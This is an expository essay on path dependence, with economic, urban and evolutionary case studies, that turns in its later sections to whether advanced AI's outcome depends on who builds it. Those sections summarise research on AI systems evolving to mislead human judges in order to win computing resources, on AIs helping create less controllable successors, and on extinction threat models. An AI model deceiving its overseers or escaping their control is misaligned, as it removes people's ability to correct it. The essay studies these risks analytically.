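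Suppose next that nobody can close an open country, so *a* is 0 while *b* is still 1 per cent. Openness is now an absorbing state, which means that a country never leaves it once it has opened. A country that starts closed will almost certainly open eventually. Its chance of still being closed is 37 per cent after a century and less than 1 per cent after five. When there is only one inescapable state and every country can reach it, countries therefore end up there wherever they started.

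Early differences become permanent when there is more than one state to get stuck in. Suppose that each year the country has a chance *a* of switching policy, in either direction, and a chance *c* that its present policy becomes permanent, perhaps because a ruler gains unbreakable control. Let *u* be the chance that a country that is open now ends up open for good. By symmetry, a closed country has a chance 1 − *u* of ending up open. An open country can lock in its policy this year, switch, or carry on as before, so

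*u* = *c* + *a*(1 − *u*) + (1 − *a* − *c*)*u*,

which gives *u* = (*a* + *c*) / (2*a* + *c*). The permanent gap between the two starting points is then *c* / (2*a* + *c*). If both chances are 1 per cent, the country that starts open has a 67 per cent chance of being open for ever, and the one that starts closed has a 33 per cent chance. If *c* is 10 per cent, the gap is 83 points, but if *c* is 0.1 per cent, it is only 5. The first choice has a large permanent effect when lock-in is likely to come before the next reversal.

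### Urns and competing technologies

In those models, a country's chance of switching is the same however long it has had its policy. Many real choices become more attractive as more people make them. For example, the encyclopedia entry *Path Dependence* points out that a railway gains more from a track gauge when more of the lines it connects with use that gauge.

The simplest model of this is the Pólya urn, named after the mathematician George Pólya. An urn holds one red ball and one blue ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats this many times. If the first four draws are red, red, blue and red, the urn then holds four red balls and two blue ones, and the next draw has a 67 per cent chance of being red.

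The proportion of red balls eventually settles, and every final proportion between 0 and 100 per cent is equally likely. The early draws have by far the most influence. If the first ball drawn is red, red has a 75 per cent chance of ending up in the majority, whereas adding one ball to an urn of a thousand changes the proportion by at most a tenth of a percentage point. The final proportion is much more predictable if the urn starts with more balls. With 100 of each colour at the beginning, it has about a 95 per cent chance of falling between 43 and 57 per cent.

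The colours in an urn have no merits, but technologies do. In Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, the economist Brian Arthur studied buyers who choose between technologies that improve as more people adopt them. Suppose half of all buyers naturally prefer technology A and half prefer B, and they arrive in random order. Each gets 10 points of value from the technology they prefer or 5 from the other, plus 2 points for every earlier buyer of the one they choose. A run might go like this:

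| Buyer | Naturally prefers | Value of A | Value of B | Buys | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 10 | 5 | A | 1 |
| 2 | B | 7 | 10 | B | 0 |
| 3 | A | 12 | 7 | A | 1 |
| 4 | A | 14 | 7 | A | 2 |
| 5 | B | 11 | 12 | B | 1 |
| 6 | A | 16 | 9 | A | 2 |
| 7 | A | 18 | 9 | A | 3 |
| 8 | B | 15 | 14 | A | 4 |

The eighth buyer prefers B but buys A, because A's lead in users now outweighs that preference. Everyone after that buys A too. Whichever technology first gets three buyers ahead takes the rest of the market, and on average one of them reaches that lead after nine buyers. Each technology starts with an even chance, and the order in which the first few people arrive decides which one wins.

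The winner can also be the worse technology. Suppose B improves by 3 points with each user, while A still improves by 2. If the first three buyers all happen to prefer A, the market locks in to A. After a hundred sales, the next buyer gets 205 or 210 points from A, but would have got 305 or 310 from B if all the earlier buyers had chosen B. This happens even though each buyer chose whatever was better at the time.

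Arthur also concluded that ordinary taxes and subsidies may not easily change such an outcome. The run in the table shows why timing matters. A subsidy of slightly more than 1 point would have persuaded the eighth buyer to choose B, but after a hundred more sales of A, it would take more than 201 points to persuade a similar buyer. Expectations can strengthen lock-in further, because people who think A will win have a reason to buy it before it is ahead.

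None of this would happen if other users added nothing to a technology's value. Everyone would then buy what they preferred, and A's share would approach half no matter who came first. The same is true if the gain from other users never exceeds 4 points, which is too little to overcome a 5-point preference. *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, Arthur's 1983 working paper on the model, uses the word *non-ergodicity* for the property that small events do not always average out. A market has this property only if the benefits of joining the majority are large enough to overcome buyers' own preferences.

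*Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to AI, suggesting that the timing and scale of a system's release may affect which lasting pattern of behaviour people and machines settle into.

### The keyboard dispute

The best-known example of lock-in is the QWERTY keyboard. In 1985 the economic historian Paul David argued that it won through an early lead. Remington began selling typewriters with a similar layout in the 1870s, when typewriters' metal arms jammed easily. Better machines later reduced the jamming, but typists learned QWERTY because most offices had it, and offices bought it because most typists knew it. August Dvorak patented a rival layout in 1936, and David cited US Navy tests in which typists who switched soon made up the cost of retraining. IIASA, the research institute that published Arthur's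 working paper, also considers QWERTY less efficient than the alternatives.

Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis disputed this in a 1990 article, *The Fable of the Keys*. They found serious flaws in the Navy's tests, as well as evidence that Dvorak himself had been involved in the testing. They also cited a 1956 government study in which typists who retrained on Dvorak's layout did no better than QWERTY typists who received extra practice. They argued that QWERTY had faced real competition from other layouts and was about as good as any of them.

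Liebowitz and Margolis seem to have the better argument about typing speed, since the evidence for a large advantage was weak. But this mostly affects how much users lost from the lock-in, rather than whether it happened. If several layouts were about equally good, users lost little when one won, and a different one could still have won if the early buyers had been different. Showing that QWERTY was bound to win would require evidence from other starting points, which we don't have because the typewriter market started only once.

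### Bombed cities

Cities give economists many more cases to compare. During the Second World War, American bombers destroyed about half the built-up area of the typical Japanese city they targeted, but left most of the country's cities almost untouched. Davis and Weinstein used this difference in *Bones, Bombs, and Break Points* (2002) to test whether a huge temporary shock permanently changes which cities are large.

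Davis and Weinstein compared the growth of 303 cities between 1940 and 1947 with their growth from 1947 to 1960. Growth during the war could also reflect older trends, so they used deaths and destroyed buildings per person to isolate the effect of the bombing. The estimate was −1.048, on a scale where 0 means that bombed cities regained none of their lost share of the population and −1 means that they regained all of it. When they also allowed for each city's growth before the war, they found that cities had made up about three quarters of their losses by 1960 and all of them by 1965. Government money for rebuilding had only a small effect.

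One objection is that most people who left the bombed cities were refugees who may have returned simply because their homes and families had been there. In the 144 cities with recorded casualties, an average of only 1 per cent of the population died, so Hiroshima and Nagasaki are the most informative cases. By the study's figures, which probably understate the losses, the atomic bombs immediately killed about 21 per cent of Hiroshima's people and 8.5 per cent of Nagasaki's. Many Japanese also feared radiation and discriminated against survivors. Both cities still returned to their earlier growth trends, though Hiroshima took somewhat longer than other cities.

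Davis and Weinstein think this happened because the bombing did not change what made each place attractive, such as a river, a coast or flat land. Their longer records support this explanation. When they ranked 39 Japanese regions by population density, the rankings in 725 and 1998 had a correlation of 0.71, although Japan had gone from subsistence farming to heavy industry in between.

The recovery is strong evidence that Japanese cities were stable, but weaker evidence that only one pattern of cities was ever possible. A ball pushed partway up a slope rolls back down whether the landscape has one valley or ten. Redding, Sturm and Wolf (2007) note in *History and Industry Location* that roads, surviving buildings and property rights may all have encouraged people to rebuild in the same places. They also point out that two studies of West German cities found some evidence of permanent changes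 after the war, although another found rapid recovery.

### Germany's main airport

Redding and colleagues looked for a shock that lasted long enough to move an industry to a different stable outcome. In 1937 Berlin had the busiest airport in Europe. Then the division of Germany left West Berlin surrounded by East Germany, about 200 kilometres from the West German border. Few people expected the country to reunite, but it did in 1990.

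| Share of passengers at the main airports | Berlin | Frankfurt |
|---|---|---|
| 1937 (pre-war Germany) | 30.8% | 9.5% |
| 1988 (West Germany) | 8.4% | 36.5% |

After reunification, Berlin's share rose slightly when the figures began to include an airport in the former East Berlin, then drifted down. Frankfurt's share hardly changed. The data end in 2002, which may be too early to rule out a slow return, but Frankfurt still handles more than twice as many passengers as Berlin, even though Berlin opened a new airport in 2020.

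Their explanation is that a hub, where passengers change planes, is very expensive to create, so an airline will move one only if the gain is greater than the cost of building another. Suppose a new hub costs 10, and a hub is worth 33 in Berlin and 30 in Frankfurt. If division reduces Berlin's value to 13, the airline gains 17 by moving to Frankfurt, which is more than the cost of the move. If reunification then restores Berlin's value to 33, the airline would gain only 3 by returning, at a cost of 10. So the hub stays in Frankfurt, even though the airline would choose Berlin if it were starting again.

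Frankfurt's airport may owe its position to a military decision. Before the Second World War it was about as busy as the airports of Munich, Hamburg and Cologne. In 1948 the American armed forces chose it as their European air terminal, and it became the main airport for the Berlin airlift, during which it gained a second runway.

Redding and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that Frankfurt had simply become the better location, as a determinist might argue. In every other western European country they examined, the busiest airport of 1937 was still the busiest in 2002, and it was in the country's largest city. Frankfurt also had no more local demand than Berlin. In 2002, about 4.6 million departing passengers came from within 50 kilometres of Frankfurt's airport, compared with 5.1 million for Berlin. Frankfurt's lead came from people changing planes or travelling from further away,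 many of whom used the airport because it was already the hub.

They also estimated what airports would gain or lose if the hub moved. A change of 2.5 million passengers a year would be worth about €0.86 billion over time. Berlin's planned new terminal was expected to cost around €2 billion, and it would be at most a third of the size needed to replace Frankfurt. These figures are rough, and we would expect lock-in to be unusually strong for airport hubs. But they are still good evidence that Germany's main airport could have been in either city and stayed there.

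### Towns that outlived their purpose

Before railways, traders on American rivers had to carry their goods around waterfalls and rapids, and towns grew up at these portage sites. Richmond in Virginia, for example, began at the falls of the James River, where tobacco growers from inland met ocean-going ships. Canals and railways then removed the need for portage. At 51 such sites in the South and along the Atlantic coast, the average share of a river's water-transport jobs fell from 13.1 per cent in 1880 to 2.6 per cent in 1930.

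Bleakley and Lin (2012), in *Portage and Path Dependence*, found that people had not left these places. In 2000, census districts within 15 miles of a portage site were about three times as densely populated as other districts, after allowing for the general effects of being near a river or near the line where the rapids occur. The difference hardly changed when they also accounted for climate, elevation and distance from the sea. Sites with a larger river basin upstream, which would once have brought them more trade, also tended to have more people.

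The natural advantage had disappeared, so it cannot explain why the towns survived. Old buildings are not a good explanation either, since only a small share of the housing dates from the age of portage, a smaller share than elsewhere in the sample. Bleakley and Lin think the towns solved a coordination problem. People and firms want to be near one another but may not care much where, so they go where others already are. This explanation is close to Arthur's model, with towns in place of technologies. Bleakley and Lin admit that some other long-lasting asset might account for the result.

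They suggest that geography may explain why their findings seem to conflict with those from Japan. Much of Japan is mountainous, so a few places are far better for a city than the rest. The American Midwest and coastal South are fairly flat, and a city could do well at many points along a river. People in Germany and the United States also had much more time to settle into a new pattern. The heaviest bombing of Japan lasted five months, while Germany was divided for four decades and portage was useful for longer still. A temporary event is therefore more likely to have permanent effects if the alternatives are about equally good and it lasts long enough for people to invest in one of them.

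### Eight versions of the same chart

Researchers studying real cities and airports have to infer what would have happened otherwise. Salganik, Dodds and Watts could observe it directly in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006). They built a website where 14,341 people, mostly from a site for teenagers, could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked.

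Some participants saw only the names of the songs and bands. The researchers used their downloads to measure each song's quality, meaning its appeal to people who didn't know what others had chosen. They randomly divided the remaining participants among eight separate "worlds", where people could see how often earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song. All eight worlds started with the same songs, no downloads and very similar listeners.

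The worlds produced different hits. In general, the best songs never did very badly and the worst never did extremely well, but nearly any other result was possible. Watts later cited a song that ranked 26th in quality but came first in one world and 40th in another. In all eight worlds, popular songs also took a larger share of downloads than they did among people who chose independently. When the researchers repeated the experiment and made popularity more conspicuous by listing the songs in order of downloads, success became more unequal and harder to predict.

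Salganik and Watts then tested whether they could steer a market. In *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008), they showed 12,207 people a list of songs whose popularity rankings they had secretly reversed. For most songs, the false ranking became true over time because people downloaded what they thought was popular. But the best songs recovered, so quality still had some effect.

Salganik and colleagues expected social influence to be stronger in real markets, which have advertising and critics. In another respect, though, their experiment may exaggerate the role of chance, because a teenager who downloads a mediocre song loses almost nothing, while an army that chooses a mediocre rifle may lose a war. The experiment is good evidence about choices where a worse option is hardly a competitive disadvantage, but much weaker evidence about choices where the disadvantage is severe.

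### Replaying the tape of life

Biologists have had a version of this argument for longer, about evolution, where competition is severe. Stephen Jay Gould, whose thought experiment Clancy adapted for technology, believed that almost any early change would have sent life in a radically different direction. *Convergence and parallelism in the evolution of plant metabolism* (2026) quotes his doubt that "anything like Homo sapiens would ever evolve again".

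The palaeontologist Simon Conway Morris disagrees. He thinks life faces a limited set of problems with a limited number of good solutions, so evolution keeps finding the same ones. *Ecology drives the degree of convergence in the gene expression* (2026) describes his comparison of evolution to a drop of water that gravity draws along a predictable path to the ocean. This image is nearly the same as Barnett and colleagues' stream and relies on a similar premise about efficient solutions.

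Conway Morris (2010), in *Evolution*, gives many examples of species that evolved similar features separately. Frogs that burrow, live in trees or live in fast streams evolved independently in Madagascar and Asia. Madagascar's poisonous frogs have no counterpart in Asia but closely resemble the poison-arrow frogs of the American tropics. He believes flight evolved at least twice, and perhaps four times, among theropods, the dinosaur group that includes the ancestors of birds.

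These examples show that convergence is common but, like lists of simultaneous inventions, they leave out the cases where it didn't happen. Jonathan Losos, who studies lizards that evolved separately on different Caribbean islands, says in WashU's *Replaying the tape of life* that convergence and its absence both happen often.

With bacteria, researchers can count the failures too. In 1988 Richard Lenski began growing twelve populations of *E. coli* from the same ancestor, in identical flasks. His laboratory moves some of each population to fresh food every day and regularly freezes samples, which researchers can later revive. All twelve populations came to grow faster than their ancestor in these conditions, and their cells became larger. These shared changes are what Conway Morris would predict.

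The flasks also contain citrate, a source of carbon that this species normally cannot use when oxygen is present. After about 15 years and more than 30,000 generations, bacteria in one population evolved the ability to use it. Leon, D'Alton and colleagues (2018), in *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment*, report that the descendants of these bacteria came to dominate that population and then diversified. After 30 years, none of the other eleven populations had evolved the ability to use citrate in the presence of oxygen.

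The necessary mutation might have been extremely rare but equally likely at any time, in which case one population was lucky. Or it might have worked only in bacteria that already had certain other mutations. Zachary Blount, a member of Lenski's laboratory, and his colleagues tested these explanations by reviving frozen samples from different stages of the population's history and letting them evolve again. In their results, published in 2008, none of 8.4 trillion cells of the original ancestor evolved the ability, and neither did any of 9 trillion cells from the first 15,000 generations. Bacteria from later samples evolved it significantly more often. So by about generation 20,000, the population had changed in a way that made evolving the ability much more likely.

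*Historical Contingency Causes Divergence in Adaptive Expression of the lac Operon* (2021) explains that earlier mutations don't affect which later ones are useful if every mutation has the same effect whatever came before. They matter when a later mutation helps only in combination with them. The same reasoning applies to inventions that are worth having only if people already have certain others.

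Conway Morris accepts that chance played a part in the citrate experiment but calls it "of only parochial relevance". He points out that most other microbes can use citrate, and that even *E. coli* sometimes does so in nature, using small loops of DNA that carry the necessary gene. This is a good reply to the question of whether life will ever find a way to use citrate, but not to the question of what will happen in a particular flask. In the flask where the ability evolved, it changed which bacteria survived, and it had not appeared in eleven similar flasks after three decades.

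The review *Contingency and determinism in evolution* (Blount, Lenski and Losos, 2018) concludes that selection often produces the same result, but becomes less able to do so as populations accumulate differences. If that holds more widely, a short separation should affect the outcome much less than a long one.

### The same system can do both

Gould and Conway Morris disagree partly because they look at different levels of detail. *Replaying the tape of life in the twenty-first century* (Orgogozo, 2015) argues that individual mutations are unpredictable but that some predictability appears at higher levels over long periods. *Genotypic but not phenotypic historical contingency revealed by viral experimental evolution* describes an experiment in which the viruses' history affected their genes but not their observable traits.

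The economic cases show a similar split. In the worked version of Arthur's model, one technology is certain to take over the market, but chance determines which one. Popularity was more unequal in all eight music worlds, though they had different hits. Most countries in western Europe have one airport that is much busier than the rest, and Germany's could have been in Berlin or Frankfurt.

The broad features are often more predictable, but they are not always the most important. Conway Morris considers the ability to use citrate a minor difference, yet the bacteria that evolved it came to dominate their flask.

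None of these studies tests whether the broad features of a whole civilisation would recur. Davis and Weinstein measured each city's *share* of Japan's population, so their results would not show anything that affected all the cities equally. Their method could not detect the effects of Japan's new constitution or the end of its empire, both of which followed from the war. Lenski's bacteria live in an environment that his staff keep constant, whereas people continually change the conditions under which they compete. Researchers also have only one global civilisation to study, so they cannot make the kind of comparison they can make among hundreds of cities or a dozen flasks.

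## Would advanced AI lead to the same end whoever builds it?

Nobody can rerun history with a different company building advanced AI, so people who think the builder's identity and intentions will hardly matter have to argue from what they know about markets, evolution, institutions or AI training. They predict different ends. Some expect machines to take over all human work. Others expect a kind of natural selection to favour AI systems that spread at people's expense. Still others expect governments and companies to stop serving people once they no longer need them, and Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares expect everyone to die.

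These outcomes could follow one another. For example, people might lose their jobs, then their influence, and eventually die out. But each argument has its own premises, and the outcome depends far more on the builder in some arguments than in others.

### Machines that replace workers

Barnett and colleagues distinguish AI that does a whole job from AI that helps a person do it. They accept that AI will mostly help people at first, because its abilities are limited. They argue that in the long run, systems that replace workers will be so much more competitive that somebody is bound to create them, even if many developers would rather build tools that help workers.

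Their example is cleaning a room. An inventor could give a human cleaner better equipment, such as a vacuum cleaner or a robotic arm that picks up rubbish, or could build a robot that does everything. Better equipment still requires a person in each room, but a company with robots could clean a thousand rooms at once without employing any cleaners. They think the same reasoning applies to virtually every job.

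Whether robots have an advantage over workers depends on their cost. Suppose a cleaner earns £90 a day and can clean 30 rooms with good equipment, which comes to £3 a room. A robot that costs £60 a day and cleans 20 rooms is no cheaper. If the robot's cost falls to £30 a day, the price of a clean room falls to £1.50, and the cleaner can compete only by accepting £45 a day. So full automation is likely if machines can do the whole job and keep getting cheaper, because the wage at which people can compete eventually becomes too low to live on.

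The example also assumes that customers care only about the result. Computers have played chess better than the world champion since the 1990s, yet people still prefer to watch human players. Some patients may pay extra for a human nurse, and a government can require human judges. Such decisions could protect some jobs, but probably not most, because buyers rarely know or care who did the work.

Drago replies that automation will create a "countermarket". People whose jobs are at risk will want tools that keep them competitive, much as the popularity of fast food helped create demand for weight-loss drugs. He suggests, for example, an AI trained on one person's data and loyal only to that person, which could use knowledge that no general system has. He expects such tools to improve quickly because they would have more customers than systems sold to employers, so their developers would learn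 faster from use. Technologies also tend to get cheaper as companies produce more of them, as solar panels did.

Drago adds that very few people can do the most advanced AI research, so their choice of project matters. Meta reportedly offered one researcher a billion dollars and had to raise the offer when the researcher refused. Drago's company builds AI for individual users, so he and Mechanize are each recruiting for the future they describe.

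Drago sees a serious difficulty with his own proposal. People would buy these tools out of their wages, so the market will shrink once automation has taken away many of those wages. He concludes that developers have to start now. This is an argument from path dependence, and Arthur's model of competing technologies suggests when it would work. An early lead for tools could last if replacing workers turned out to be only slightly cheaper. If replacing them became ten times cheaper, the lead would only delay full automation. Drago also relied on AI agents being unreliable, as they still were when he wrote in 2025. That part of his case is weaker now that agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

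Even if Barnett and colleagues are right, full automation doesn't determine who benefits. Drago quotes an earlier essay in which Barnett put the chance that wages will fall below subsistence at about one in three within 20 years and two in three within a century. He reasoned that land and energy are limited, so if machines can do anything a worker can, wages may eventually fall to the cost of running a machine, which could be less than the cost of feeding a person.

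People could still live well on investments or payments from the state. Mechanize expects this because rich countries already redistribute a great deal of income, and it cites Qatar as an encouraging example. Drago points to the many other oil-rich states whose rulers prospered while most people suffered. The same degree of automation could therefore lead to very different societies, depending partly on who owned the machines and what the government was like beforehand.

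*Water Above the Ocean*, a reply to Mechanize by a self-described "technodeterminist", makes a similar point about the British Empire. It argues that Britain was too small to keep its colonies for ever, so they would all have become independent. But Canada and Australia became independent slowly and peacefully, while India's independence came with hundreds of thousands of deaths and left it with border disputes that continue today. A correct prediction that all three would become independent would have left out most of what mattered to the people living there.

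### Selection among AI systems

In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), Nick Bostrom described a future in which competition gradually removes whatever makes life worth living. Beings that spend all their resources on work and reproduction would outnumber those that also spend time on play, art or friendship, even if nobody wanted this. He thought only a world authority able to control evolution could reliably prevent it.

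Hendrycks (2023) argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that traits that help AI systems spread will become more common, and that many of these traits expand the systems' influence at people's expense. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) restates this argument and calls such traits "selfish", whatever the AI's motives. For example, an AI behaves selfishly in this sense if it helps people develop successors that are more intelligent but harder to understand, because people then have less control over them.

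To conclude that selection will lead to the same end whoever builds the first systems, one needs six premises:

1. **Variation.** AI systems differ in ways that affect how widely they spread.
2. **Inheritance.** New systems resemble the ones they came from.
3. **Differential success.** Some systems leave more copies or successors than others.
4. **No coordinator.** Nobody can stop the process or change what it rewards.
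5. **One best strategy.** The same traits win whatever mixture of systems exists at the start.
6. **Enough time.** Selection continues until it has erased the differences between the first systems.

AI development seems to meet the first three premises. Companies release several models, build new ones with the help of old ones, and withdraw those that sell badly. But these premises imply only that AI systems will evolve, not in what direction. For thousands of years, dogs have varied, inherited traits, and differed in how many offspring they had, and they became tamer than wolves largely because people kept the tame ones.

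The lack of a coordinator is therefore the premise that people can most obviously change. Companies now decide which AI systems to copy, and governments can restrict what companies release. Whether they can coordinate these decisions depends on the kind of competition between firms and between states that made Amodei's proposals so hard to carry out. If they fail, each company will still have a choice but will feel forced to choose whatever sells.

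There may also be no single best strategy. Suppose AI agents trade for their owners, and each agent either deals fairly or cheats. Cheating brings a quick gain, but the victim then stops trading, so two fair agents earn more from a lasting partnership.

| | Partner deals fairly | Partner cheats |
|---|---|---|
| **A fair agent earns** | 3 | 0 |
| **A cheating agent earns** | 2 | 1 |

If agents meet at random and 60 per cent are fair, a fair agent earns 1.8 on average and a cheat earns 1.6. Owners will copy the fair agents, making them still more common. If only 40 per cent are fair, a fair agent earns 1.2 and a cheat 1.4, so cheating spreads instead. Selection is equally strong in both cases but leads to opposite outcomes, and the companies that release the first large batch of agents determine which one occurs.

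Trivedi and colleagues think most social situations have several stable outcomes like this, some much better than others. They imagine restaurant-booking systems that make false reservations to secure tables for their users. Restaurants' own systems respond by overbooking, and hundreds of people go without dinner while tables stand empty. Every system does what its owner wanted, so a well-meaning builder would not have prevented the failure, but requiring a deposit for every booking might have.

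Digital copies can be exact, so an AI that gained enough control early on could keep copying itself unchanged. Selection would then have very little variation to act on, however much time passed, and the first builder might affect the outcome more than anyone who came later.

### When AIs design their successors

*A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) makes some of these premises precise by modelling what happens when AI systems design the next generation and people decide which designs to run.

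He starts from a classic result by the biologist Ronald Fisher. Without mutation, a population's average fitness, meaning the rate at which its members reproduce, rises each generation by the variance in fitness divided by the average. For example, if half a population has fitness 1 and half has fitness 3, the average is 2 and the variance is 1, so the next generation's average is 2.5. Mutations can cancel this gain because most of them are harmful. An AI that redesigns itself may change almost everything in one step, so Fisher's guarantee does not apply.

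Harris therefore replaces small random mutations with an endless branching tree of possible programs:

- Evolution starts from one program, and each program can design several different successors. *Qₙₘ* is the probability that program *m* designs program *n*. People do not control these probabilities.
- People choose each program's fitness, *fₘ*, which is the amount of computing they give to its descendants.
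- If *yₘ*(*t*) is the amount of program *m* running in generation *t*, then the amount of program *n* in the next generation is

*yₙ*(*t* + 1) = Σₘ *Qₙₘ* *fₘ* *yₘ*(*t*).

In words, each program's output of successors is proportional to its fitness, and its designs determine what those successors are.

Fitness need not rise in this model. Suppose each program designs only one successor, and that successor is slightly worse than the program that designed it. People who want better programs then have none to choose, so fitness falls in every generation.

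A program's own fitness is also a poor guide to its long-run success. Suppose program X has fitness 5 but all its descendants have fitness 1, while program Y and all its descendants have fitness 2. If each line starts with one copy, X's line has 5 programs after two generations and Y's has 4. After ten generations, X's line still has 5 and Y's has 1,024. Harris calls a line's average growth per generation over the very long run its *lineage exponent*, which is 1 for X and 2 for Y.

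Fitness does converge if the model meets two further conditions. First, there must be an upper limit on the fitness of reachable programs. Second, every program must have at least some fixed chance, η (the Greek letter eta), of producing a locked copy of itself, a condition Harris calls *η-locking*. A locked copy has the same fitness as the original and can only produce more locked copies.

For example, suppose a program has fitness 2, its newly designed successors all have fitness 1, and η is 10 per cent. A tenth of its offspring are then locked copies, which double every generation while the others only replace themselves. After five more generations the locked copies make up 78 per cent of the population, and after ten, 99 per cent. So a good design survives even if its redesigned successors are worse. Harris proves that under these two conditions, average fitness approaches the highest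 reachable level and almost the whole population ends up close to it.

Both conditions are necessary for his proof. If each program merely has some chance of designing a successor at least as good as itself, average fitness can rise and fall forever. If fitness has no upper limit, a new program can be so successful that its offspring far outnumber all the earlier locked copies, and a large share of those offspring may be failures. This can happen repeatedly.

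The builder can still make a difference under the theorem, because its conclusion depends on the starting program and on what earns computing time, both of which people choose. "Reachable" means reachable from the starting program, so another company's first program could lead to a different tree with a different maximum. Harris also proves only that *fitness* converges. The programs themselves keep changing, and two programs with the same fitness may treat people differently.

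The model has implications for alignment once it includes deception. Suppose human judges decide which AIs get more computing power, and an AI can earn up to 10 points of fitness by being useful and up to 3 more by misleading the judges. If usefulness and deception evolve independently, selection favours an AI that scores 13 and is as deceptive as possible. In ten generations, such an AI would outgrow an honest one that scores 10 by a factor of nearly 14. Even a builder who wanted honest AI would get this result if the judges rewarded deception without noticing it.

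Harris suggests basing AIs' reproduction on well-defined tasks that a computer can score. AIs might still exploit flaws in the scoring, but fooling people would no longer help them. This seems a good idea for mathematics or programming, but it is harder to apply to political advice or medical care, where people often disagree about what a good answer is. Even if AIs score well on average, a single dangerous program among millions may be enough to cause a disaster.

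Harris acknowledges that the AIs in his model do not communicate, form alliances or respond to what people do. The model also assumes that people keep control of computing, so it cannot show what would happen if AI systems acquired computing for themselves. Within those limits, the model is stronger evidence that the rules of selection affect the outcome than that selection leads to one fixed end.

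### Institutions that no longer need people

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that people could permanently lose control of their future even if every AI does what its owner asks, no AI seizes power, and AI progress is gradual.

They think people influence large institutions both through explicit choices, such as how to vote or what to buy, and because institutions need people. In the United States, about 60 per cent of economic output goes to paying for labour and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent, so companies depend on people as workers and customers. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and soldiers can refuse orders. If AI can do all this more cheaply, institutions will have less reason to keep people healthy, educated or content, and votes may also come to matter less.

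Kulveit and colleagues note that states living on oil revenue depend less on taxing their citizens and tend to be less responsive to them. Advanced AI could have a similar effect, and possibly a stronger one, because rulers with oil still need people to staff the police and the army, whereas a government with enough advanced AI might not.

Culture could change in a similar way. Ideas have always needed human minds to spread, so an idea that destroyed its believers tended to die out with them. AI systems can now pass ideas to one another. Early in 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes behaved as an emotional and hostile character named Sydney. People published their conversations with it, and these became training data for later models. Users could then bring out similar behaviour in another company's model with a few lines of text. The harm was small, but no company had planned for the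 character to spread.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In the milder one, people may be richer than ever but have little say in what happens. In the more extreme one, they cannot afford land, energy or food because AI-run businesses outbid them.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments may fail to correct the economy, and voters may fail to correct governments, because a remedy in one place can move the problem to another. If AI takes most jobs, a government could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. This would prevent poverty, but citizens would then depend for money on a government that no longer depended on them. The researchers also think companies would use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion. In their view, nobody yet has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping the process.

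The philosopher Petr Jedlička criticises this account in *Why do we need social singularity?*, mainly because nearly all the feedback in it makes matters worse. In the account, each loss of human influence makes further losses easier, and hardly anyone fights back. He points out that new technologies have often provoked organised resistance. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the early 1830s. In 2023 American screenwriters went on strike partly over AI. The people AI threatens are often highly skilled, which may make it easier for them to organise.

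Jedlička also doubts that the outcome would be the same everywhere. The European Union protects workers more than the United States does, and China's government keeps tighter control over companies and public debate. The builder's circumstances already affect how AI systems behave. Some Chinese models refuse politically sensitive questions, in line with Chinese rules, and xAI promoted its Grok chatbot as "anti-woke". Jedlička thinks such early choices may have lasting effects on later systems.

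Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for the point at which the expectation of advanced AI changes society enough to redirect the technology. Fisher and Severini worried that belief in AI's inevitability would make companies and governments race to build it. Jedlička argues that the same belief might frighten enough people into stopping it, which would make the prediction false.

This criticism is partly unfair. Kulveit and colleagues ask whether people would coordinate to resist, and they give reasons to expect failure, including surveillance that could break up protests before they grew. Past resistance is also mixed evidence. The machine-breakers lost, and Jedlička accepts that their direct effects were often short-lived and that gradual disempowerment remains possible. But he is right that an argument for a global and permanent outcome has to explain why differences between countries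 would disappear. Competition might remove them if countries that kept people in charge became much poorer or weaker. If those countries fell only slightly behind, different systems could survive side by side for a long time.

The timing of resistance therefore matters. A general strike works while employers need workers, and a government hesitates to fire on crowds while its soldiers might refuse. Laws made during that period could preserve some human influence afterwards, for instance by giving citizens their own shares in AI companies instead of payments that a government can withdraw. Norway offers limited encouragement. It was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one, but it still taxes its people and needs their work, so it has never faced the full problem.

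### One result for every builder

Yudkowsky and Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, make the most extreme claim in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that if any company or country builds a superintelligence (an AI far better than people at nearly every mental task) with anything like present methods, everyone on Earth will die. Their argument has roughly these steps:

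1. Developers do not write an AI's goals. They adjust billions of numbers until the AI behaves well in training, and such an AI may have goals that differ from what they intended.
2. A superintelligence with different goals would have other uses for the energy and materials that people need to live, and would be able to take them.
3. Nobody could learn from the mistake and try again.

They illustrate the first step with evolution, which gave people a taste for sweet food because sugar supplied energy. People then invented sweeteners that supply almost no energy. An observer of our ancestors would have had trouble predicting this.

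The builder's character plays no part in these steps. A kind founder and a cruel dictator would use much the same training methods, and on this view both would lose control. The outcome is therefore nearly decision-independent with respect to who builds a superintelligence, because the probability of extinction is about the same, and close to 1, whichever company does it. But that probability is far lower if nobody builds one, so Yudkowsky and Soares are not fatalists, and they campaign for an international ban.

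Their claim allows for superintelligences that differ from one another. Training might give one AI very different goals from another, and each might do something different with the Earth. But they claim that the part of the outcome people care about would be the same, because people would be dead in every case.

Whether it matters who builds advanced AI depends mostly on how much a careful company can reduce the risk with present methods. If a careless company had a 90 per cent chance of causing extinction and a careful one had a 30 per cent chance, the choice between them would matter more than almost any other decision in history. Even a difference between 95 and 85 per cent would matter a great deal. To establish that the builder doesn't matter, Yudkowsky and Soares need to show that careful companies could not reduce the risk by even ten percentage points.

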